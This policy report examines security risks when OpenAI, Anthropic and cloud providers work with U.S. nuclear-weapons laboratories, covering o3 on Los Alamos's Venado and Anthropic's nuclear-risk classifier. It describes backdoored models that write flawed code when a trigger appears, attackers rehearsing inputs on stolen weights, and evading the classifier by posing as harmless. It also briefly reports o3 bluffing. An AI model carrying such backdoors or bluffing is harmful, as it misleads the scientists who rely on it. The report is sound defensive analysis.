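# Security risks of bringing frontier AI developers into U.S. nuclear-weapons laboratories

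## The weapons laboratories, the AI companies and the security concern

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous part of the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) that designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Since 2024 its laboratories have begun working with frontier AI developers (companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and with the large cloud providers that host such models. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want both the laboratories' weapon secrets and the companies' models, which a rival would otherwise have to build for itself.

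In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS research intern Jacob Wentz argues that the partnerships give hackers more ways in and more to steal. Wentz also argues that they make Washington more likely to mistake a theft for an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Judging these claims takes some knowledge of what the laboratories do, how they guard information, and what an AI company brings into them or takes out.

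### The NNSA and its laboratories

Weapons are the NNSA's largest job, but in its budget request for fiscal year 2026 the Department of Energy (2025) also listed keeping nuclear material away from terrorists and supplying the Navy with nuclear propulsion. Three laboratories do the scientific work on weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, are the design laboratories. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes Los Alamos as responsible for the "safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package", the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. According to the trade site ExecutiveBiz, Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, does the non-nuclear engineering and fits the weapon to the missile or aircraft that delivers it. The weapons complex also includes the Nevada test site and production plants such as Pantex in Texas, Y-12 in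 Tennessee and the Kansas City campus, all of which appear in NNSA's list of operating contracts.

Contractors run all of these laboratories. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the contractors' owners: Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M at Los Alamos; Bechtel, the University of California, Babcock & Wilcox and Amentum at Livermore; and Honeywell at Sandia. Private organizations have handled weapon secrets for decades, but an AI developer differs from them because it provides its main product to millions of other customers over the internet, and the NNSA accounts for a very small share of its business.

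The laboratories' interest in computing goes back to the end of nuclear testing. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and since then its warheads have aged and engineers have replaced parts in them. Each year someone has to certify, without exploding one, that a warhead with thirty-year-old plutonium or a newly made component would still work. To do this, scientists simulate the explosion on supercomputers and check the results against the records of more than a thousand old tests and against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026) carries a Wall Street Journal report by Heather Somerville on a new source of such experiments, a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that is meant to subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast.

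The phrase "no longer tested" needs a caveat. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests the weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle what the order meant. The Nevada site still conducts large underground blasts, but the one NNSA (2026) announced in September used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' small nuclear tests.

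The specialists consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) opposed a return to full nuclear testing because, they said, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. If they are right, part of the American lead consists of old test data and the computer codes fitted to it, and a rival could narrow the gap by stealing those files as well as by testing.

### Layers of information, and the air gap

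Much of the science in a weapons laboratory is ordinary published research, and the rules for the rest depend on what the information is.

| Layer | What it covers | Who may see it | Where it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Papers, data and software that the laboratory has cleared for release | Anyone | The open internet |
| Controlled unclassified information | Unclassified material that a law or government-wide policy tells agencies to protect, such as export-controlled technical data or details of site security | People with a lawful government purpose | Unclassified networks with extra safeguards, which usually still connect to the internet |
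| Secret | Information whose disclosure could do "serious damage" to national security | People with a clearance and a need to know | Closed, classified networks |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear-weapon design, the production of nuclear material, and its use for energy | Specially cleared people with a need to know | Closed networks with specific authorization for it |

The last two rows overlap. Secret is a level based on how much harm a leak would do, while Restricted Data is a category that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines by subject. A document in that category also has a level, which is why "Secret/Restricted Data" is a common marking. On the usual reading of the Act, information about weapon design is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has decided to classify it. A model that assembled a design insight from open papers could therefore, in principle, produce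 Restricted Data on an unclassified machine.

Weapons laboratories hold a good deal of unclassified information that outsiders would still want, such as staff lists, purchase orders for an unusual alloy, the schedule of a computing cluster and error reports from simulation software. Combined, these can reveal what a laboratory is working on, who does the work and where it is having trouble. Most of the dispute over the AI partnerships concerns this material, which can be called "nuclear-adjacent information", rather than warhead blueprints.

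The classified networks sit behind an air gap: no network connection links them to any outside system. An intruder abroad with a stolen password has nothing to log in to. An air gap also makes theft harder at the far end, since malicious code that does get inside has no line over which to send out what it finds. (Security specialists call this last step exfiltration.)

But people carry software and data across the gap every day, because a computer that never received any would soon be useless. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, most likely on a portable drive, and damaged the centrifuges there. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried malicious code into the U.S. military's classified networks. An air gap also gives little protection against an insider with a clearance, or against a supplier whose product arrives with a flaw already in it. And it protects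 only the copy behind it, so someone could still find the same fact, or one close to it, in an email or on a partner's server.

An air-gapped network can be large and connect many sites. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret/Restricted Data in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. Administrator Brandon Williams said that it would connect the agency's "labs, plants, and sites". An intruder in such a network could reach other systems on it. CSIS similarly cautions that the classified weapon systems, though kept on closed networks, "are not immune", and that the unclassified environments around them are much more porous.

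### What each side wants

AI appeals to the laboratories because it could speed up their work. A full simulation can occupy a supercomputer for a long time. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on national-security uses, describes the main shortcut, the surrogate model. Scientists run the full simulation many times, train an AI model on the results, and then use it to estimate the outcome of new cases much faster. They can then save the full simulation for the cases that look interesting. The department also wants "digital twins", computer models of existing weapons that predict how they will age. It sees uses for AI in finding new materials and in manufacturing, and it hopes that AI could "drastically reduce" the time needed to field a new weapon.

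The laboratories have built their own surrogate models for years and do not need OpenAI for that. They lack a general-purpose model that can write code, read decades of reports and reason about new problems, and few organizations outside the frontier developers can train one. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes AI as "a pivotal race" and counts its industry partnerships among its strengths. Brian Spears, Livermore's director of AI, leads an incubator for developing public-private partnerships, according to his biography on OpenAI's forum. There is also a defensive motive. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls for immediate changes at the NNSA laboratories, arguing that patching older systems will not be enough once machine intelligence is available at scale.

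The first thing AI companies stand to gain from the laboratories is data. Wentz argues that models improve with more computing and richer data, that developers are running short of good text to collect from the internet, and that the laboratories can offer two other sources. One is an archive of scientific records, much of it raw and unstructured. The other is new data, made by simulating nuclear reactions, decaying materials or weapon effects in fine detail. A model could propose an experiment, a laboratory supercomputer could run it, and the result could train the next model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a similar case in November 2025. BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data* quoted him as saying that to turn private AI investment toward science, "you need the data sets that are contained across our national labs."

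Computing, at least in the sense of more chips, is a lesser draw for the companies. The laboratories' machines matter to this loop because they run specialized simulations, and the laboratories are still adding to them. In July, Bennet (2026) reported on the latest two in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The remaining attraction is government work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. A company that can serve a nuclear-weapons laboratory has a strong reference for other defense customers.

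### The policy behind the partnerships

Two documents from July 2025 made the push official. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House issued on July 23, calls scientific data a "national strategic asset" and recommends secure computing environments within the Energy Department where AI can work on restricted federal data. It would have agencies give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit, as far as practicable. For security, it recommends that defense, homeland-security and intelligence agencies help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also calls for new technical standards so that data centers handling the government's most sensitive material can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The plan provides no money for these recommendations.

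Three weeks earlier, Congress had appropriated $150 million in the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), available until September 30, 2026. It told the energy secretary to have the national laboratories work with U.S. industry to clean and structure the department's scientific data for use in AI, and to start "seed efforts" toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering. The models were to reach researchers through an "American science cloud", a system of government, academic and private computing. The department then planned a public-private consortium to carry this out, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*, which relayed the news to researchers at the University of Wisconsin.

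Section 50404, which Wentz treats as a foundation of the weapons laboratories' partnerships, fits that role only loosely. It covers data "across the National Laboratory complex", with no exemption for the three weapons laboratories, but the uses it names are microelectronics and new energy technologies. A more directly relevant part of the same law, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), gave the NNSA itself $115 million, available until September 2029, for "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence". That is about 3 percent of the $3.9 billion the section provides to the agency, most of which goes to buildings, warheads and production.

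Section 3117 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* later limited the NNSA's AI spending to the agency's own nuclear security missions. Organizations outside the Energy Department can still use NNSA laboratories for a national-security AI program if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with the weapons work. The section does not offer AI developers subsidized time on weapons supercomputers.

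### The CSIS argument, claim by claim

Wentz probably wrote the article in August or September 2025. It discusses the Action Plan of July 23 and cites Sean Cairncross as national cyber director, a post he took up in August. Wentz also urges Congress to renew a law on sharing cyber-threat information "before it expires", which was due to happen on September 30. The article therefore came before the Genesis Mission, the federal program of AI for science that President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, and well before the Secret/Restricted Data cloud. Wentz notes that nobody had yet designed the American Science Cloud, so the article's claims about that system are forecasts.

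The argument contains four claims of risk, and they do not stand or fall together.

**More points of entry.** An attack surface is all the points where an intruder could try to enter a system or take data from it. Wentz argues that every new partner and cloud connection adds to it, and that as the laboratories harden their own systems, an intruder has more reason to target a weaker partner. The article's example is Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that used hijacked cloud accounts and stolen API keys (the passwords one program uses to identify itself to another) to collect sensitive data. Whether this technique would work against the laboratories' partnerships depends on what the partners hold and how they connect, which the article does not examine.

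**Richer targets for theft.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Wentz reasons that China and other rivals would gain a lot from stealing unreleased weights or training data because they have less computing power than the United States. The article cites FBI warnings that foreign states are targeting American AI firms, and breaches that OpenAI reported. This is good evidence that thieves want AI secrets, but weaker evidence that the partnerships raise the risk of theft, because the same thieves would want the same secrets if no developer had ever worked with Los Alamos. The partnerships change that risk only if they put a copy of the weights in a new place, or make the models more valuable by feeding them laboratory data.

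**Mixed environments.** This is the most distinctive of the four. Training systems, data-staging areas and collaboration tools often run in the less restricted parts of a laboratory. Wentz writes that putting a company's AI work there creates "grey zones" in which a thief seeking commercial secrets could also take nuclear-adjacent information. Wentz cites no case of this happening. Confirming the claim would require finding commercial and nuclear-adjacent material on the same systems, or accessible from the same accounts.

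**Escalation.** Even a commercial thief could look like a spy mapping nuclear systems. Wentz expects an intrusion that seemed to touch the weapons program to bring a much harsher response than ordinary espionage, with fewer of the "usual brakes" on the decision. Scholars of conflict call this inadvertent escalation, in which one side mistakes the other's act for a deliberate provocation. Wentz again argues from plausibility and cites no case. The obvious place to check is the record of past intrusions into the weapons complex.

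Wentz lists several benefits of the partnerships and does not oppose them. AI models in the laboratories' secure computing centers could expose faults in the stockpile early, or detect and counter intrusions as they happen. The article cites work already under way: tools at Sandia for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, Livermore's tracking of proliferation, and OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Only the last clearly involves a frontier developer, and none comes with a measured result, so the benefits are about as speculative as the risks.

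Another benefit is deterrence. Some thieves may decide against stealing from an AI company if the theft might provoke as strong a response as an attack on the nuclear complex. This relies on fear of the same outsized response that the escalation claim describes, and it works only on a thief who knows that a given server has a nuclear connection and expects to be caught. Wentz concedes that some attacks go unanswered because it is hard to work out who carried them out, and a nuclear connection does not make this easier. A cautious thief could also avoid the laboratory and steal from the company or a university partner instead, the shift that Wentz predicts under the first claim. Deterrence would then protect the laboratories but leave the AI secrets about as exposed as before.

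### Four things that "embedding" can mean

Wentz writes of "embedding" AI in the laboratories' missions and "co-locating" it with their systems. Those words cover at least four arrangements, which differ in what moves and in which direction.

In the first arrangement, as in the Venado deployment, a company copies its model weights into the laboratory. The model runs on the laboratory's own machines, behind an air gap if necessary, and the scientists' questions never leave. Weapon information is then no more exposed to the outside than before, except for the risk that the software introduces a flaw. The company takes on more of the new risk, because someone else now guards an additional copy of its weights.

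Laboratory staff can also use a model hosted by the company, which sends their questions outside the laboratory. Even if no one types anything classified, a year's record of what a few thousand weapons scientists ask about is highly sensitive information related to nuclear weapons, and it is stored in the logs of the company or its cloud provider. An intruder needs only an account or an API key to start reading those logs, which is how Silk Typhoon worked.

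Third, knowledge could pass from the laboratory to the company. The Department of Energy notes that the NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. A developer that wants its model to refuse dangerous questions needs some guidance on which questions are dangerous. Curated scientific data of the kind described in section 50404 could also pass to the company. A laboratory cannot take back such knowledge after sharing it. If the company trains a model on it, the weights may retain traces that anyone who stole a copy of them would also get.

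The last arrangement is a shared platform, where several organizations keep data and run models in one cloud. The number of organizations matters a great deal. Amazon provides the Secret/Restricted Data cloud for the NNSA's own laboratories and plants, whereas the law describes the American science cloud as spanning government, universities and private firms. The sensitive part of both is the control plane, the administrative layer that operators use to create accounts and grant permissions. An intruder who captures it does not need to break into each organization separately.

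## OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

OpenAI's deployment on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, is the clearest case of an AI company copying its model weights into a nuclear-weapons laboratory. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI, the laboratory and one journalist who visited, none of whom had much reason to discuss in detail how someone might break in.

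### From the agreement to the launch

Los Alamos and OpenAI's collaboration began with a joint study, which the laboratory announced in July 2024, of whether frontier models could help someone misuse biological knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). An agreement of January 30, 2025 extended the collaboration to work involving nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI announced the agreement at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration.

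OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Most of the uses it listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. OpenAI described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases". Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) was more direct, announcing the same day that Venado would move to a classified network, where Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

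Venado was then about a year old and ran unclassified research. Los Alamos National Laboratory says one team worked with a German research center to develop a single AI model that could describe how any material behaves, even in extreme conditions. Foreign partners cannot easily continue a project on a classified machine. The move to classified work cut off some research projects, though the laboratory has not published a list.

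The weights arrived in May 2025. An OpenAI representative came with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model that the company had released to its ordinary customers the month before. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026 and published that April. (Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

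The sources disagree about when Venado became a classified machine. Vox dates the move to August 2025, after scientists had used the model for all kinds of research. But the laboratory reported the move on May 1, and in August said it had happened "earlier this year". The laboratory's version is probably right, since it published its first statement at the time. It also fits the use of briefcases, which *The classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter essay, attributes to the air gap, since nobody can download a model onto a network with no outside connection. The date matters a little for security because, on Vox's timeline, the weights were outside the classified network over the summer, whereas on the laboratory's they went straight onto it.

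On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. It named two uses: studying how plutonium ages and making sure guardrails against biological threats work. As plutonium decays, its radiation knocks atoms out of place and leaves helium trapped in the metal. Weapons scientists need to know when this damage starts to affect the pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. Teresa Robbins, then the NNSA's acting administrator, added that the agency was using its computing to analyze diagnostic data, design experiments and improve how it runs its facilities.

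o3's own contribution to this work is not public. When Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that scientists can give a simulated weapon a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways", he was describing supercomputer simulation, which long predates chatbots. A language model could plausibly write and debug the simulation code, read old reports or suggest what to test next. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped that AI could help find an explosive that is safer to drop and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. Neither Lang nor the laboratory has published a result from o3 on weapons work. The clearest evidence that scientists find it useful is demand, which Grider said was immediately overwhelming, adding that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

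### Which models run there now

OpenAI's o3 is the only model publicly identified by name as running on Venado. NNSA (2025), in its own version of the August announcement, mentioned only "o-series" models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called o3 "then-frontier" in a May letter to congressional leaders but did not mention a replacement. Later in 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory marked a year of the partnership with a headline about increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory files all its AI news under "Super Intelligence", so the phrase does not identify a model. A newer OpenAI model may well be running on Venado by now, but the public record does not show whether one is.

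Other frontier developers do not seem to have a similar deployment at the weapons laboratories. The contracts Biddle obtained, which cover Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as OpenAI, are with the Pentagon, not the NNSA. Lehane wrote that Venado "remains the exception" among government computers, though he was asking Congress to secure more computing for frontier models and had reason to stress the shortage. Amazon supplies the NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud, but this is a platform, not a frontier model.

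The laboratories also have their own chatbots. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) says that in May 2024 it became the first site in the nuclear security enterprise to give employees a chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, for sensitive but unclassified questions. Los Alamos has Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that searches old weapons documents. The laboratory has not said which company's model Terrier uses.

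The next deployments will probably be larger. NNSA (2026) expects two new Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, to be fully operational in 2027 and 2028, later than the summer 2026 debut that Vox reported. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The agency says the computers' processors will support "agentic" AI, meaning models that take a series of actions on their own instead of only answering questions.

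### What crosses the boundary

An air gap prevents remote logins from abroad, but a working AI system still needs things from outside the network. The table separates what the parties or a reporter have described from what is likely based on how classified networks usually operate.

| What moves | On the public record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and software, going in | OpenAI brought o3's weights in briefcases, under armed guard | The laboratory also imported software to run the model, and scanned the files before loading them |
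| Updates, going in | OpenAI first spoke of o1 and then delivered o3; it has announced no later delivery | Each new model or repair needs another physical transfer |
| Company staff, going in and out | OpenAI promised advice on AI safety from researchers with clearances | Some of its engineers helped with the installation and may return to fix faults |
| Prompts and answers, staying inside | Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktops, on a system with no internet connection | Encrypted links carry the prompts between sites, and the logs stay on government machines |
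| Finished work, going out | Nothing specific to Venado | Reviewers check a file before it moves to a less protected network |

To steal the weights before they reached Los Alamos, a thief would have had to rob an armed courier or copy the files at OpenAI. Copying the files would have been easier and would not have involved Los Alamos.

Tampering is a more serious concern at this point. An attacker who could alter the model or the software that runs it, at OpenAI or one of its suppliers, would not need to get past the air gap, because the laboratory would carry the altered version across. The usual defense is a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the file is altered. The laboratory can use it to confirm that the package in the briefcase is the one OpenAI packed, but not to detect tampering that happened before OpenAI packed it.

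The model also depends on code from outside OpenAI. NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied Venado's hardware, which needs their software. According to another headline on Los Alamos National Laboratory's news page, most of the laboratory's computing now runs on OpenCHAMI, an open-source framework for managing large systems, though it is not clear from the headline whether this includes Venado. Anyone can inspect open-source code and propose changes to it.

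Each update the laboratory imports gives an attacker another chance to get malicious code across the boundary. Importing fewer updates reduces that risk but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, though only someone already inside the boundary can exploit them.

Cleared OpenAI researchers remember what they learn at the laboratory, and a spy could recruit one or trick one into discussing the work on an ordinary phone. The promised review of use cases may also be revealing, because someone has to describe each use case for the reviewers. A list of the problems that weapons scientists want help with is itself highly sensitive nuclear information. If OpenAI keeps such a list on its corporate network, an intruder there could read it without breaching the laboratory. OpenAI and the laboratory have not said where the reviews take place or who sees them. Visits by executives seem less worrying.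 OpenAI's head of platform engineering toured the site on launch day, and the photograph in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) shows him at a Manhattan Project building that is now part of a national park.

The arrangement most clearly improves security by letting scientists ask classified questions without their prompts reaching the logs of a company or its cloud provider. To read the prompts on Venado, an attacker would need a cleared person with an account at one of the three laboratories, or malicious code inside the network and a way to get the data out. The arrangement should be compared with other ways scientists might use AI, because they were going to use it anyway. By January 2025, the national laboratories already used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications".

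### Risks inside the air gap

The scientists who spoke to Vox were relaxed about AI. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, said that people wrongly imagine the laboratory is building Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the particle accelerator, called AI "just more math". But they were answering questions about AI catastrophe, and someone who dismisses that risk could still worry about a spy using a chatbot account.

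Tampered weights could not send secrets across the air gap, so the main danger is that the model gives wrong answers. Experimenters have trained language models to behave normally until a chosen cue appears in the prompt, and then write flawed code. At a weapons laboratory, the cue could be the name of a simulation program or an alloy. The model would pass every ordinary test because the testers would not know which words to try, and inspecting its billions of weights would not reveal the hidden behavior.

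A change like this would be hard to do well, because the attacker would have to guess how scientists phrase their questions and produce an error subtle enough to get past people who check simulations against old test data. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tampered with o3. Still, the laboratory received a finished product whose training it did not control. Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Vox that "on a really big scale, we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". In earlier decades the government often directed the development of such technology from the start and could build in its own checks.

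A planted error in o3's work would be harder to recognize because the model also makes honest mistakes. In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the Vox article, one reader replied that o3 was willing to bluff about almost anything, and hoped that the laboratory used it only for tasks whose results someone could verify. A scientist who finds a wrong constant in o3's code will probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability and correct it, which protects the simulation but means that nobody would investigate. Dependence on the model is also a problem, because if the laboratory did find something suspicious and had to switch it off, work would be interrupted at three sites.

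Removable media can still carry malware in, as they did with Stuxnet and the 2008 flash drive, and an insider can also use them to take files out. AI mainly changes how an insider finds the information. Until recently, someone looking for the history of a fault in plutonium pits had to know which archive to search and what the reports called the fault. They might have had to request dozens of reports, and each request could have made a librarian suspicious.

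Terrier shows how much of that work software can remove. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its staff connected separate archives, including production records from the closed Rocky Flats plant, which made most of the country's pits. They used a "knowledge graph", a map of weapons terms and how they relate, and had language models summarize documents and extract keywords. The program's manager estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to index everything. Researchers can now search more than two million classified documents by asking questions in ordinary language, including follow-up questions.

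The laboratory lists clearance and need-to-know among the obstacles that Terrier's developers had to overcome, but does not explain how they did it. Terrier uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant documents and then builds an answer from them. The software can therefore control access by removing documents the user is not authorized to see before the model reads any of them. Access to the summaries and the graph also needs to be restricted, because a link between two terms can itself be a secret. Training a model directly on the documents would prevent this kind of filtering, because their contents would be mixed together in the weights and no filter could reliably separate them for each user.

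What an insider could gain is limited. Vox wrote that the move to a classified network gave the chatbot access to some very sensitive nuclear-weapons data, but o3 can't necessarily open every file on that kind of network. The same article describes nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on physical drives, off any accessible network, and no one has said that o3 can search Terrier's archive. A chatbot can also help catch a spy. The laboratory probably logs each question under the user's name, in which case an explosives designer who suddenly asked about site security would leave a clearer trail than someone browsing in a library.

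The number of people with Venado accounts is not public. Los Alamos alone has around 18,000 employees, though many of them would have no reason to use a classified supercomputer. The number matters because an attacker needs only one account holder. Since three laboratories share Venado, that person could be in California or New Mexico.

### Whether the weights are safer at Los Alamos

Some AI security specialists want frontier models kept in facilities much like Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, from April 2025, notes that copying a model's weights is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to the files. It therefore proposes data centers with thick walls, armed guards and air-gapped computers. Venado already has the guards and the air gap. On this view, the partnership makes AI secrets harder to steal because it entrusts them to people who have protected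 nuclear secrets for eighty years.

Commercial data centers looked less secure when these assessments appeared. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale where level 5 means keeping out the most capable states, and said that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that wanted to give American AI companies the option of level 5 within three years, by about mid-2028. Companies may have improved since, but it is probably still easier to steal model weights from a service with millions of customers than from a classified machine with no outside connection.

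So the copy at Los Alamos is probably among the best guarded that OpenAI has. But the original weights stayed on the company's systems when the briefcases left for New Mexico, and OpenAI kept serving o3 to customers from commercial data centers. A thief can therefore target whichever copy is easiest to reach.

Keeping a copy of the weights at the laboratory raises the overall chance of theft, even if the laboratory is more secure than the company. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a foreign service has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from the company and a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the laboratory, and that the two attempts are independent. If it tries both, its chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if the laboratory had no copy. The chance would fall to 1 percent only if the company deleted all its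 other copies, which it cannot do while it sells the model.

A sensible thief would target the least protected copy of a model's weights, so adding a well-guarded copy on Venado doesn't make OpenAI's secrets safer. It adds only a little risk, which weakens Wentz's claim that working with the laboratories exposes models to more theft. How thieves might take weights from the company itself matters far more to OpenAI than anything that happens on Venado.

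The age of o3 further lowers the stakes of a theft. By May 2026 OpenAI no longer counted it as a frontier model, so a spy who smuggled it out of Los Alamos would have risked prison to steal an outdated product. The risk would be greater if the laboratory received a model before its public release, but OpenAI would still hold the original, because it would have trained the model in its own data centers.

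The copies of o3 outside the laboratory create a different problem for it, because an attacker can practice on them. Anyone with an OpenAI account could learn how o3 responds to misleading documents or oddly worded requests. Someone with stolen weights could search automatically for inputs that make it fail, without the company noticing. An insider, or a document planted in an archive, could then deliver the chosen input on the classified side. The air gap does not prevent this practice, but the attacker would still need a way to get the input in and some luck that it works on the laboratory's particular setup.

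The argument also depends on the copies being alike. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a factsheet from August, proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, "including unique weapons testing data", to build frontier-class models. Vox wrote that such data is already used to train AI, but did not say that anyone had retrained o3 on it. A model trained on this data would probably count as Restricted Data. The company would have no copy, so a thief would have to steal the model from the laboratories, and would get a capable AI model that had also been trained on some of the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests.

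## Anthropic's nuclear safeguards work with the NNSA

Only someone who knows nuclear weapon secrets can tell whether a chatbot gives them away. In April 2024 the NNSA began testing Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Through this work, Anthropic later learned some of what the government knows about which questions should cause concern.

### Testing Claude in a top-secret environment

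The NNSA's specialists first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet by acting as people trying to misuse it. They then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use, so the tests probably ran on one of Amazon's classified clouds.

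A company would have trouble doing this alone, partly for legal reasons. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland, who had used interviews and public information to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that the science was public, but objected to "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a model's output the same way. An Anthropic employee who got a working bomb design out of Claude might lack the clearance to hold it and the expertise to tell that it was right.

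Testing on the government's side also protects the results. If an NNSA expert marked Claude's answers right or wrong, the transcript would confirm information that the government has never confirmed in public. Anthropic did not publish the findings, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The secrecy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, or how much weapons knowledge a thief would gain by stealing its weights.

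### How the classifier works

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign. Anthropic described the process in August 2025. The NNSA supplied a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that someone may be trying to develop a weapon rather than just asking about reactors, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team, which used it to build the classifier.

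Testing the classifier required sample conversations, but the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' chats. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

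The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and did not flag any benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly, which headlines reported as "96 percent accuracy."

All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so from these figures, harmful prompts made up about 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or 73 percent, of the test. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 were benign. The classifier flagged none of the benign prompts, which is encouraging, but one that wrongly flagged 3 percent of benign conversations would still flag none out of 80 about one time in eleven.

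That uncertainty matters because almost all real traffic is benign. Suppose that Claude has 10 million conversations, that 20 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags one benign conversation in a thousand. It would flag about 19 of the 20 attempts and 10,000 benign conversations, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, it would flag 300,000 benign conversations.

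Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic and got false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, in which software reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. In the example above, a second step that cleared 99 percent of the false alarms would leave 100 innocent conversations and 19 correctly flagged ones, which a few people could read.

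The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately alarming prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This was a fair test of whether the classifier works outside the laboratory, but an easy one, because a spy would try to make their questions look harmless, for example by posing as a student. Anthropic reported that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic but did not give an error rate.

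### What a thief could learn from it

The most sensitive material is the record of the red-teaming and the classified reasoning behind the indicators. Nothing public suggests that the NNSA gave Anthropic either. An intruder in Anthropic's network would look for the indicator list, the classifier, the test prompts and the flagged conversations.

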